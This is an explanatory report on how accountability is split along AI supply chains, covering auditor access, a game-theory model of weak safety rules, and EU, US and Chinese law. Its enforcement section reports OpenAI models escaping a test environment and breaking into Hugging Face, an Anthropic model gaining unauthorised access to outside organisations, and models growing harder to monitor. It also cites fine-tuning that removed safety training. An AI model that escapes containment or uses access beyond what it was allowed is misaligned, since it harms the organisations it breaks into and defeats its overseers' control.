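Providers withhold information for two main reasons, competition and security. For 27 indicators in the 2025 Index, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive position. Google argued that someone who knew the amount of computation, the model's design and a summary of its data could reconstruct more of Google's approach, and that disclosing the data's sources could help people plant harmful material in them.

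Google's argument about combining facts is partly right. Anyone who knows the number of operations and training tokens can estimate the number of parameters using the rule of thumb for training computation. That might save a competitor some experiments, though it would still need the chips and the engineers. The argument is much less convincing for facts such as how often a provider enforces its use policy. Security also doesn't always require secrecy, since eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point.

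Both objections apply mainly to publishing information, and an auditor can examine information without publishing it. Handing out copies of the weights would be risky, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors run their analyses on the provider's computers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version, then submit them to run on the real one.

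Even without seeing the weights directly, an auditor might be able to reconstruct parameters from certain intermediate results. Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes about requests for such results. For the most sensitive work, auditors could go to a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements would bind auditors as they bind employees. Employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them.

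Security is still a good reason to limit how many people get deep access to the strongest models. An auditor needs that access to look for a hidden objective or a suppressed ability, and a provider can grant it to a few vetted people at reasonable risk. A researcher studying age bias usually doesn't need it, and would gain more from a promise that the provider won't close their account.

A provider's need for secrecy or security doesn't justify letting it choose its own auditors. US law requires financial auditors of public companies to avoid conflicts of interest and to follow common standards that their clients don't write. An AI auditor who depends on the provider to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the provider never asks for it.

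## How responsibility is lost along the supply chain, and which link to regulate

In the earlier example of the hiring tool that marks down older applicants, a rejected applicant complains to the employer, which bought the tool from a software company. The software company blames the foundation model it built on. The model provider replies that it never sold a hiring tool and that the fault probably lies in the fine-tuning, and any of them could be right.

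This is an example of the problem of many hands, in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in 1980 in a study of public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in 1996. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that AI services have made the problem harder to solve. A software company used to assemble parts from several suppliers into a product that it controlled. Now each supplier may run its own part on its own computers, so nobody controls the whole product.

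### How dependence and distance defeat accountability

Cobbe and her co-authors treat accountability as a relationship in which an organisation must explain its actions to somebody who can impose consequences, such as a regulator. Unequal dependence between firms weakens this relationship. A provider with thousands of customers hardly notices when one hiring firm leaves, but the hiring firm may have no product without the provider. The provider can therefore set the contract's terms, and it typically keeps the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaims legal responsibility for what happens when people use it.

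Providers also tend to call themselves "processors" of personal data in these contracts. Under European data protection law, a processor only follows its customer's instructions and has fewer duties than the customer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers claim this role even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. Courts and regulators can judge a company by what it does rather than by the contract's wording, but only after somebody brings a case or opens an investigation.

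The other obstacle is that firms can't see far along the supply chain. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see. A proper risk assessment requires knowledge of how a model was made and how people will use it, and often no single firm has both. Providers could ask customers more about their plans, as banks must, but they would see only a step or two further.

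Better disclosure would help less with faults that arise from a combination of parts. Reed and colleagues note that such a risk may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. System prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything, are an example. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that each organisation along the supply chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the product then becomes biased, a company can't tell whether the cause was its own prompt, an earlier one, or an interaction between the two.

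Companies can also distance themselves from a problem by outsourcing the work involved. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researcher David Gray Widder describes how OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of people who labelled traumatic material for ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them. Nike had at first said much the same about the sweatshops that made its shoes.

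### What engineers consider their job

Contracts explain only part of this, because the people who build AI systems also tend to think that harm is someone else's responsibility. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI practitioners in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals.

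The participants readily accepted that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone outside their team should deal with it. Those furthest from a finished product felt they had the least control. One compared the work to making machines that make pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

An engineer in the middle of the supply chain built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because other people had written them, and he thought the client who deployed the service should answer for biased translations. But the people closest to users did not take responsibility either. A technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers,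 and wanted to be involved even less.

The way companies divided up the work reinforced these attitudes, and so did growth. At one company, engineers filled in the ethics assessment while a researcher who regularly talked to customers had no part in it. One participant knew all the current clients and was confident that none did harm, but did not expect to be able to keep track of 10,000.

There were exceptions, usually when someone had seen the people affected. A client asked one team for software to track "objects" in a garment factory. An engineer who watched the client's videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised the software would report them for taking a break. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

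Widder and Nafus recruited interviewees partly through people they knew, so their interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the interviews ended before ChatGPT appeared. Still, they suggest that general appeals to responsibility are unlikely to achieve much. The translation engineer sincerely believed that bias was the next person's job, and ethics checklists that assume an engineer understands and controls the whole system do little to change such a belief. Telling each firm which tasks it is responsible for would be more useful.

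### What a hospital and its patients can ask for

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four things that people harmed by an AI product may want: recourse, which stops the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which keeps it from happening. Each requires a remedy that is possible in practice and a responsible party that agrees to it or has to accept it.

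They illustrate this with an imaginary example from hospitals. One AI model turns doctors' speech into notes, a patient-records system stores the notes, and a second model uses the records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The maker of the speech model releases an update that works better overall but gets some medical terms wrong when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis warnings become less reliable, doctors respond too slowly, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker has lost customers because of the update, and may not know that its product depends on the speech model.

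What the hospital can obtain depends on who owns the parts.

| What the hospital wants | One firm supplies everything | One firm supplies both models | Every supplier is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | It may have to give up the whole package | It may have to give up both models | It can change its sepsis model, but the new one may rely on the same faulty notes |
| Correct the fault | The supplier can do this most easily, but sets its own priorities | The records company may notice the change and press for a correction | This is difficult if the suppliers don't know about each other |
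| Get compensation | The supplier can blame the way the hospital set up the product | The supplier has little reason to offer any | Competing suppliers may offer refunds, and a lawsuit is simpler if the hospital can trace the fault |
| Prevent a repeat | The supplier can test updates on the whole system | The records company can watch for harmful changes | Suppliers have reason to adopt shared standards |

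The case is invented, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It does show that having fewer companies in the supply chain doesn't necessarily mean more accountability. A single supplier can find the fault more easily than three separate companies can, but it can also decide that the fault isn't urgent, and the hospital then has nobody else to turn to.

Patients are in a weaker position under all three arrangements. They have no contract with the company whose update caused the problem and have probably never heard of it. They can't switch off the model or demand an older version. Unless the hospital notices the problem and acts on their behalf, they can do little except seek compensation afterwards, perhaps in court.

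### Three ways to assign responsibility

One principle is to give responsibility to whoever has the most knowledge and control, which for the biased hiring tool means different firms for different tasks. The model provider knows most about the pretraining and can change the model. The toolmaker chose the instructions and the examples for fine-tuning. The employer knows the vacancy and can see the pattern of rejections. But knowledge and control don't always go together, since the employer can't correct the model and the provider never sees the rejections.

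Reed and colleagues favour a version of this principle that divides responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but leaves primary responsibility with the regulated user, here the employer. If regulators consider only what firms already know, however, a toolmaker that doesn't know about age bias because it never tested for it would have less responsibility than a competitor that tested.

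Another principle is that whoever profits should be responsible for the harm. This addresses Cobbe and colleagues' complaint that providers earn money from uses for which they disclaim responsibility. But every firm in the chain profits from the hiring tool. Suppose the employer pays the toolmaker $50,000 a year, of which $5,000 goes to the model provider. Dividing responsibility by revenue would assign the provider a tenth, even if the bias came entirely from pretraining. A provider that gives its weights away might bear none, while the cloud company that rents out the computers would bear some. Profit seems a better guide to who can afford to compensate people than to who should prevent the harm.

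The third principle assigns responsibility to the firm that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose it would cost the provider $2 million to correct the age bias in its model, and each toolmaker $50,000 to correct it in a product. If 200 toolmakers use the model, they would spend $10 million in total, so it is cheaper for the provider to act. If fewer than 40 use it, they would spend less than the provider, which should leave the correction to them.

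This gives an economic reason for the moral claim by Bommasani and colleagues, in the Stanford report, that providers owe greater care because their choices spread so widely. In the example, the provider's duty grows with the number of products that inherit the flaw, even though the flaw stays the same. But the claim doesn't excuse anyone downstream. A toolmaker can remove graduation dates from applications for almost nothing, and an employer can cheaply compare how often the tool rejects people of different ages. The main difficulty is that nobody knows all these costs in advance, and each firm has a reason to exaggerate its own.

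Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a guide to managing AI risks, mainly for model providers. In the guide, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) tell an organisation to take on a risk-management task if it has, or could develop, enough information or capability to act constructively. It should also take on the task if it has substantially more information, capability or opportunity than others in the supply chain.

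The phrase about developing capability covers firms that choose not to look, because a toolmaker that could learn to test for age bias would have to do so. The rule can also give several firms the same task. The provider would test its model for age bias and the toolmaker would test the product, and neither could use the other's testing as a reason to skip its own. Some work would be duplicated, but that seems reasonable because it would close the gaps in responsibility that left the rejected applicant's complaint unresolved. The rule's weakness is that it is voluntary and lets each firm decide whether it has enough information to act.

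### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Lawmakers can go further and set a minimum safety standard, but must then decide which firms have to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how setting the standard for the toolmaker alone could backfire. That choice seems sensible because the toolmaker's product has a definite use that a regulator can test.

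The model has a regulator, a general-purpose producer (the model provider) and a domain specialist (the toolmaker). The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to share the revenue. The producer builds the technology to some level of performance and safety, and the specialist improves it further or walks away, in which case neither earns anything. Customers pay more for better performance and greater safety. Each firm pays for its own improvements, and each improvement costs more than the last.

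The main result already appears in a simpler version in which safety is the only quality that matters. Let P be the level of safety the producer reaches, F the final level after the specialist's work, and s the producer's share of the revenue. With the simplest possible costs and prices,

producer's payoff = s × F − P²

specialist's payoff = (1 − s) × F − (F − P)².

Suppose a contract splits the revenue evenly. Without any rule, each firm does best by adding 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

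Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the producer earn more by doing no safety work. The specialist must then raise the level from 0 to 0.40 alone. This costs it 0.16, less than its 0.20 of revenue, so it complies. The producer also receives 0.20 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

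Without the rule, the producer would not have tried this. If it had done nothing, the specialist would have added its usual 0.25, and the producer would have earned only 0.125 from the product. With the floor, the producer can count on somebody else to do most of the missing work.

### When the effect disappears

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue and costs rise in this way. The range of such floors can be narrow. In the example, a floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the producer would lose more revenue by stopping work than it would save. A floor of 0.50 or more can't backfire either, because it requires at least the level the firms would have reached without it. The floors that backfire lie just below that level, and their range is wider when the producer takes a larger share of the revenue.

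The range of floors that backfire can narrow further when the firms negotiate their shares after they know the rule, as they do in the full model. If they choose the split that gives them the most money together, a floor of 0.40 no longer backfires. They reduce the producer's share to about 40%, which makes it just worthwhile for the producer to keep working on safety, and the final safety level stays at 0.50. By the same formulas, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.50 now backfire, so the loss of safety is at most 0.06. Laufer and colleagues work through a floor of 0.49, where the loss is 0.01. In their simulations, this floor also backfires under three other common models of negotiation.

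The effect also depends on the producer doing some safety work without a rule, which in the model requires customers who pay for safety. Employers buying the hiring tool may not pay for fairness, since age bias harms applicants, who aren't the customers. In that case, the producer may have been doing little about fairness without a rule, and even a weak floor would help. The model's warning is more relevant to medical software, because a hospital that buys an unsafe product can expect angry patients and lawsuits.

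### Stricter rules, and rules for both firms

The formulas also show what happens under other rules. The table assumes an even split of revenue throughout.

| Safety floor | Producer's level | Final level | Producer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Producer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
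| Producer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict safety floor on the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the producer then does only enough work to keep the specialist in the deal, and the specialist earns nothing. A small firm expecting this would probably never enter the market. Floors on both firms achieve the same final safety at a lower total cost, because two moderate efforts cost less than one large one. Both firms also earn more than they would without any rule.

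The two firms can't easily reach this result by agreement. Once the producer has raised its level to 0.50, the specialist does best to add 0.25, whatever it promised earlier. The producer can foresee this, so it doesn't make the investment. A rule that binds both firms lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

In the table, the producer does best when a strict rule applies only to the specialist. Google and Microsoft may also have had this self-interested reason for lobbying in the European Union for duties on downstream firms, although companies would usually prefer that someone else do the work anyway.

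A regulator worried that a rule for the specialist will backfire can also require the producer to maintain its current level of safety work, which should add little burden. In the example, the regulator would combine the floor of 0.40 for the specialist with a floor of 0.25 for the producer. The producer could then no longer stop its safety work, and final safety would stay at 0.50. In practice, the producer's current level would be difficult to measure, since much of its safety work takes place out of sight.

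### What the model leaves out, and what the data show

Real supply chains have more than two firms, and in the map by Cen and colleagues some of them supply each other in loops. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists but only one producer, in which a safety floor for the specialists alone lowers safety for two of them. If there were several producers, a toolmaker could leave one that neglected safety. This would weaken the backfiring effect, but only if the toolmaker could tell which models were safer before choosing one, which the accountability horizon makes doubtful.

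The equations don't describe open-weight models well. In the equations, a producer that receives no share of the specialist's revenue does no safety work, with or without a rule, yet real developers do give open-weight models some safety training. The equations also allow the specialist only to add to the producer's safety work. In practice, a downstream firm can remove it, as shown by the experiment that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples. In other cases, the specialist can't make up for what the producer neglected, perhaps because the fault lies in pretraining data the specialist has never seen.

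The model assumes perfect enforcement, in which the regulator can measure safety as a single number and no firm breaks the rule. If toolmakers expected inspectors to miss most violations, a producer could not count on toolmakers to do the safety work it neglected, so it would have less reason to neglect that work. But toolmakers would also take the safety floor less seriously, so poor enforcement is not a good solution.

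No field data yet test the central prediction. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game that included both performance and safety, and again found that floors just below the unregulated level could backfire. The result held across many combinations of rules and revenue shares, but every version makes the same assumptions about how firms behave. Widder and Nafus's interviews come closest to evidence about behaviour. The translation engineer they interviewed left bias to the client, much as the producer in the game leaves safety to the specialist. However, no rule required the client to deal with bias, so the interview can't show that such a rule would have made the engineer do less.

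A proper test would compare model providers' safety spending before and after a government regulated only downstream firms. The European Union is unlikely to provide such a test, because its duties for model providers took effect before those for high-risk systems. A country that regulated hiring tools or medical software but not model providers would be a better case to study, if the providers shared their spending figures with researchers.

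## How the law divides duties between model providers and those who build on them

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to give each firm in the supply chain its own duties. It distinguishes providers of general-purpose AI models from providers of AI systems, who turn models into products, and it gives deployers a shorter list of duties. The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

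### What every model provider owes

This table follows the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page and adds the duty in Article 54 to appoint a representative.

| Duty | Who receives the result | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities | An up-to-date file, handed over on request |
| Explain the model's capabilities and limitations | Firms that build it into their systems | Documentation with a minimum list of contents |
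| Respect EU copyright law | Nobody directly | A policy that covers rights holders who have opted out of data mining |
| Summarise the training content | The public | A published summary on the AI Office's template |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | The AI Office | An appointment before the model goes on the market |

The authorities get more information about a model than customers do. The minimum list for customers, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, use policy, licence, architecture, number of parameters and input formats. It also includes the type and source of the training data and how the provider curated it. It omits the provider's test results and the amount of computation used in training, which go only into the authorities' file. Providers can also protect trade secrets. A customer could argue that it needs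 some test results to gain the "good understanding" of the model that the law requires, but it would have to persuade the provider or a regulator.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write either set of documents or appoint a representative. To qualify for this exemption, they must make the weights, architecture and usage information public, and the licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only for security. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. A firm that builds on a small open model may therefore get only the weights and a public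 summary, though it can test the model as much as it likes.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations, even if training isn't complete. It can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's answers to companies' questions, it generally can't argue that its safeguards have removed the risk.

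*Article 55* of the law, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to test their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect their models and the computers they run on. In the Commission's view, reportable incidents include cyberattacks, theft of the weights, and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

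### One hiring tool, from the model to the employer

Suppose a toolmaker fine-tunes a hosted model to rank job applicants and sells the result to employers under its own name. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidelines from May 2026 that class such a tool as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. Software that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen could be exempt, but software that chooses the qualifications would be high-risk.

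The toolmaker is the provider of a high-risk system from the start, no matter how little it changed the model. Once the duties apply, it will have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep logs and design the tool so that people can supervise it. Before selling the tool, the toolmaker must also assess whether the tool meets these requirements, attach the CE mark found on other regulated products and register the tool in an EU database.

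The model provider might document that the training text came from public web pages and how it filtered that text, but not necessarily how the model treats an application from a 58-year-old. Article 25 of the Act is meant to fill this gap. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes amendments from July 2026, the toolmaker and the supplier of its AI model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply.

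The required written agreement should help a firm like the maker of the imaginary admissions tool AutoRa, which had to look for bias in training data it couldn't see. But the two firms still have to negotiate the terms, and a small toolmaker has little leverage over OpenAI or Google. Makers of components released under an open-source licence are exempt from the requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, a toolmaker that downloads a Chinese open-weight model would therefore need a written agreement with the model's developer, even though the developer may not know that the toolmaker is using it.

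The employer is normally a deployer and must assign competent people to oversee the tool. It takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or uses a system for a high-risk purpose when it was not high-risk before. The original maker must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand.

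The draft guidelines give providers another reason to rule out high-risk uses. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and excludes nothing, the guidelines treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Letting providers opt out has some merit. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that without an opt-out, a customer's changes can draw a firm with no high-risk business into supporting high-risk compliance. A fairer rule might let a provider refuse to help only if it also makes some effort to stop the uses it forbids.

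### The duties that have not started

The employer and the toolmaker don't have to do any of this yet. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for hiring tools and most other listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers wanted to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that firms would use to comply.

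For sixteen months, the Commission can fine a model provider over its documentation, but no authority can enforce the Act's high-risk duties against a firm whose tool rejects older applicants. Laws against age discrimination still apply, but an applicant must suspect that something went wrong before using them.

The gap will last longer for some products. According to Mayer Brown, a system already in service when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives a toolmaker a reason to launch before December 2027. The toolmaker probably couldn't benefit for long, because providers retire old models and switching to a new one may well count as a significant change.

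National authorities will enforce many of the high-risk duties, and some countries are not ready. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

### When fine-tuning makes a new provider

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations,

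threshold = 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1 × 10^25 operations.

Very few firms come close to this threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 1 × 10^25 operations would take roughly 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at $2 an hour. If the toolmaker fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on a million job applications of 500 tokens each, it would need about 1.2 × 10^21 operations by the rule of thumb for training computation, or a ten-thousandth of the threshold for that model. A firm that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

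A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took, since the minimum information that providers must give customers doesn't include it. If the modifier can't estimate the figure, the Commission uses the legal threshold for that kind of model instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24, and a third of 10^23 for the rest. The modifier can therefore face a much lower limit because the provider didn't disclose the figure. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, the true limit would be 1 × 10^26, thirty times the substitute.

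The one-third rule still stands, although the Commission may change it as modifications get larger. It rightly spares companies such as Indeed, but it misses small changes with large effects, such as the ten examples that undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. The Commission could still argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, but the one-third figure wouldn't support that argument. A separate trigger for removing safety training would cover such cases better, at least when the modifier is a company that regulators can find.

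Distillation is another way to stay below a threshold. A developer that distils another model must generally count the computation used to generate the answers it trains on, unless those answers are publicly available, but not the computation used to train the original model. A distilled model can therefore gain abilities that took a lot of computation to develop while staying well under 10^25, though the Commission can still designate it individually.

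The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pretraining run as a single model. If that model was on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period may cover a much-improved version that the provider releases today under a new name.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Providers that don't sign the Code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other way.

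The safety chapter always requires signatories to assess four risks: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over a model; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider might still conclude that age bias is not a systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risks as dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker models can be biased too.

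The Code also covers responsibility within a provider, which can be as hard to locate as responsibility between firms. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains that each provider must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning particular risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The provider must give the people it assigns enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would make it harder for an engineer to assume that safety is somebody else's job, as many of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did.

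Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some substance, since the Code requires a "healthy risk culture", a phrase that appears nowhere in the Act's list of duties. The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because companies that sign know which measures the Commission expects, while Meta has to design its own without knowing whether the Commission will accept them. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

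Gardhouse and colleagues have the opposite concern, that companies have too much discretion under the Code and too much influence over technical standards. The Commission will consider updating the Code at least every two years, which may be slow for a document about AI agents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model taken off the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

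The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Downstream firms can now also complain to the Office that a model provider has broken its duties, which is useful if they can't get proper documentation. But PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that these firms must identify themselves to the Commission. Some may hesitate to report a supplier they can't replace. Only the separate whistleblower tool, for people with a professional connection to a provider, allows anonymous reports.

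Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them to Euractiv two days later. Her office asked how developers of the most advanced models protect them from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

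These questions followed several security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. However, Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

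In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. By November it was asking them how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

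### Models that stay inside the company

The first investigations may depend on whether the Act covers a model its maker has never released. OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

The legal commentator Zhang Ying, writing in Huxiu (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026), sees a structural gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release, and most duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market. A company could therefore have a dangerous model in its laboratory that does not yet legally count as a general-purpose model.

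Eliška Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that companies can't assume that keeping a model in-house keeps it outside the law. The European Commission's interpretation partly supports her. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or if its use affects people's rights there. One of the AI Act's recitals makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

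The rule about versions could also matter here, because the Commission would treat a released model and an unreleased version that the company is testing as the same model if both came from the same pretraining run. An entirely new research model is the hardest case, and the company is likely to know least about what it can do. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle whether the Act covers such a model, probably after a company challenges a fine.

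### California, New York and the White House

American law places duties mainly on the developers of the strongest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, much less than the EU's maximum fines for companies of that size.

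SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models inside a company. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Zhang notes that the law also counts retraining towards its computation threshold, and that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further by listing development itself as a trigger for regulation.

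New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that made it similar to California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law imposes duties on the maker of a hiring tool unless the maker also trains a frontier model. Other American rules cover such tools. New York City, for example, requires an independent audit before employers use automated tools to screen candidates. But the audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss the bias against older applicants.

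The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

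Unusually, the accord includes Nvidia, a chip maker far upstream of the companies that most AI regulation covers. But it includes no commitments from the many firms that build on the signatories' models, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face no penalty.

### China's rules for public services

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to organisations that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must be registered with the authorities. A company that builds on someone else's model is expected to use one that has gone through this process.

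Chinese regulators also tell app makers to display the name and registration number of the model they use. This is close to the label that the Stanford researchers proposed, though it doesn't list the model's weaknesses. The system serves censorship as well as safety, but it shows that such labelling is practical. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover an employer's private hiring tool or a laboratory's unreleased model.

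| Link in the supply chain | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | No | No | Nvidia | No |
| Model provider | Yes | Above 10^26 operations | Five signatories that train models | If it serves the public |
| Firm that fine-tunes a model | As a model provider, normally above a third of the original computation | Only if it counts as a frontier developer | No | If it serves the public |
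| Maker of a hiring tool | From December 2027 | No | No | If it serves the public |
| Employer that uses the tool | From December 2027 | No | No | No, for private use |
| Model used only inside its maker | Disputed | Yes, for large developers | Internal controls | No |

### Objections from companies and campaigners

Companies complain that the EU's rules are hard to interpret, and CADE calls the provisions on models some of the Act's most complex and contested. Researchers share some of this concern. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines.

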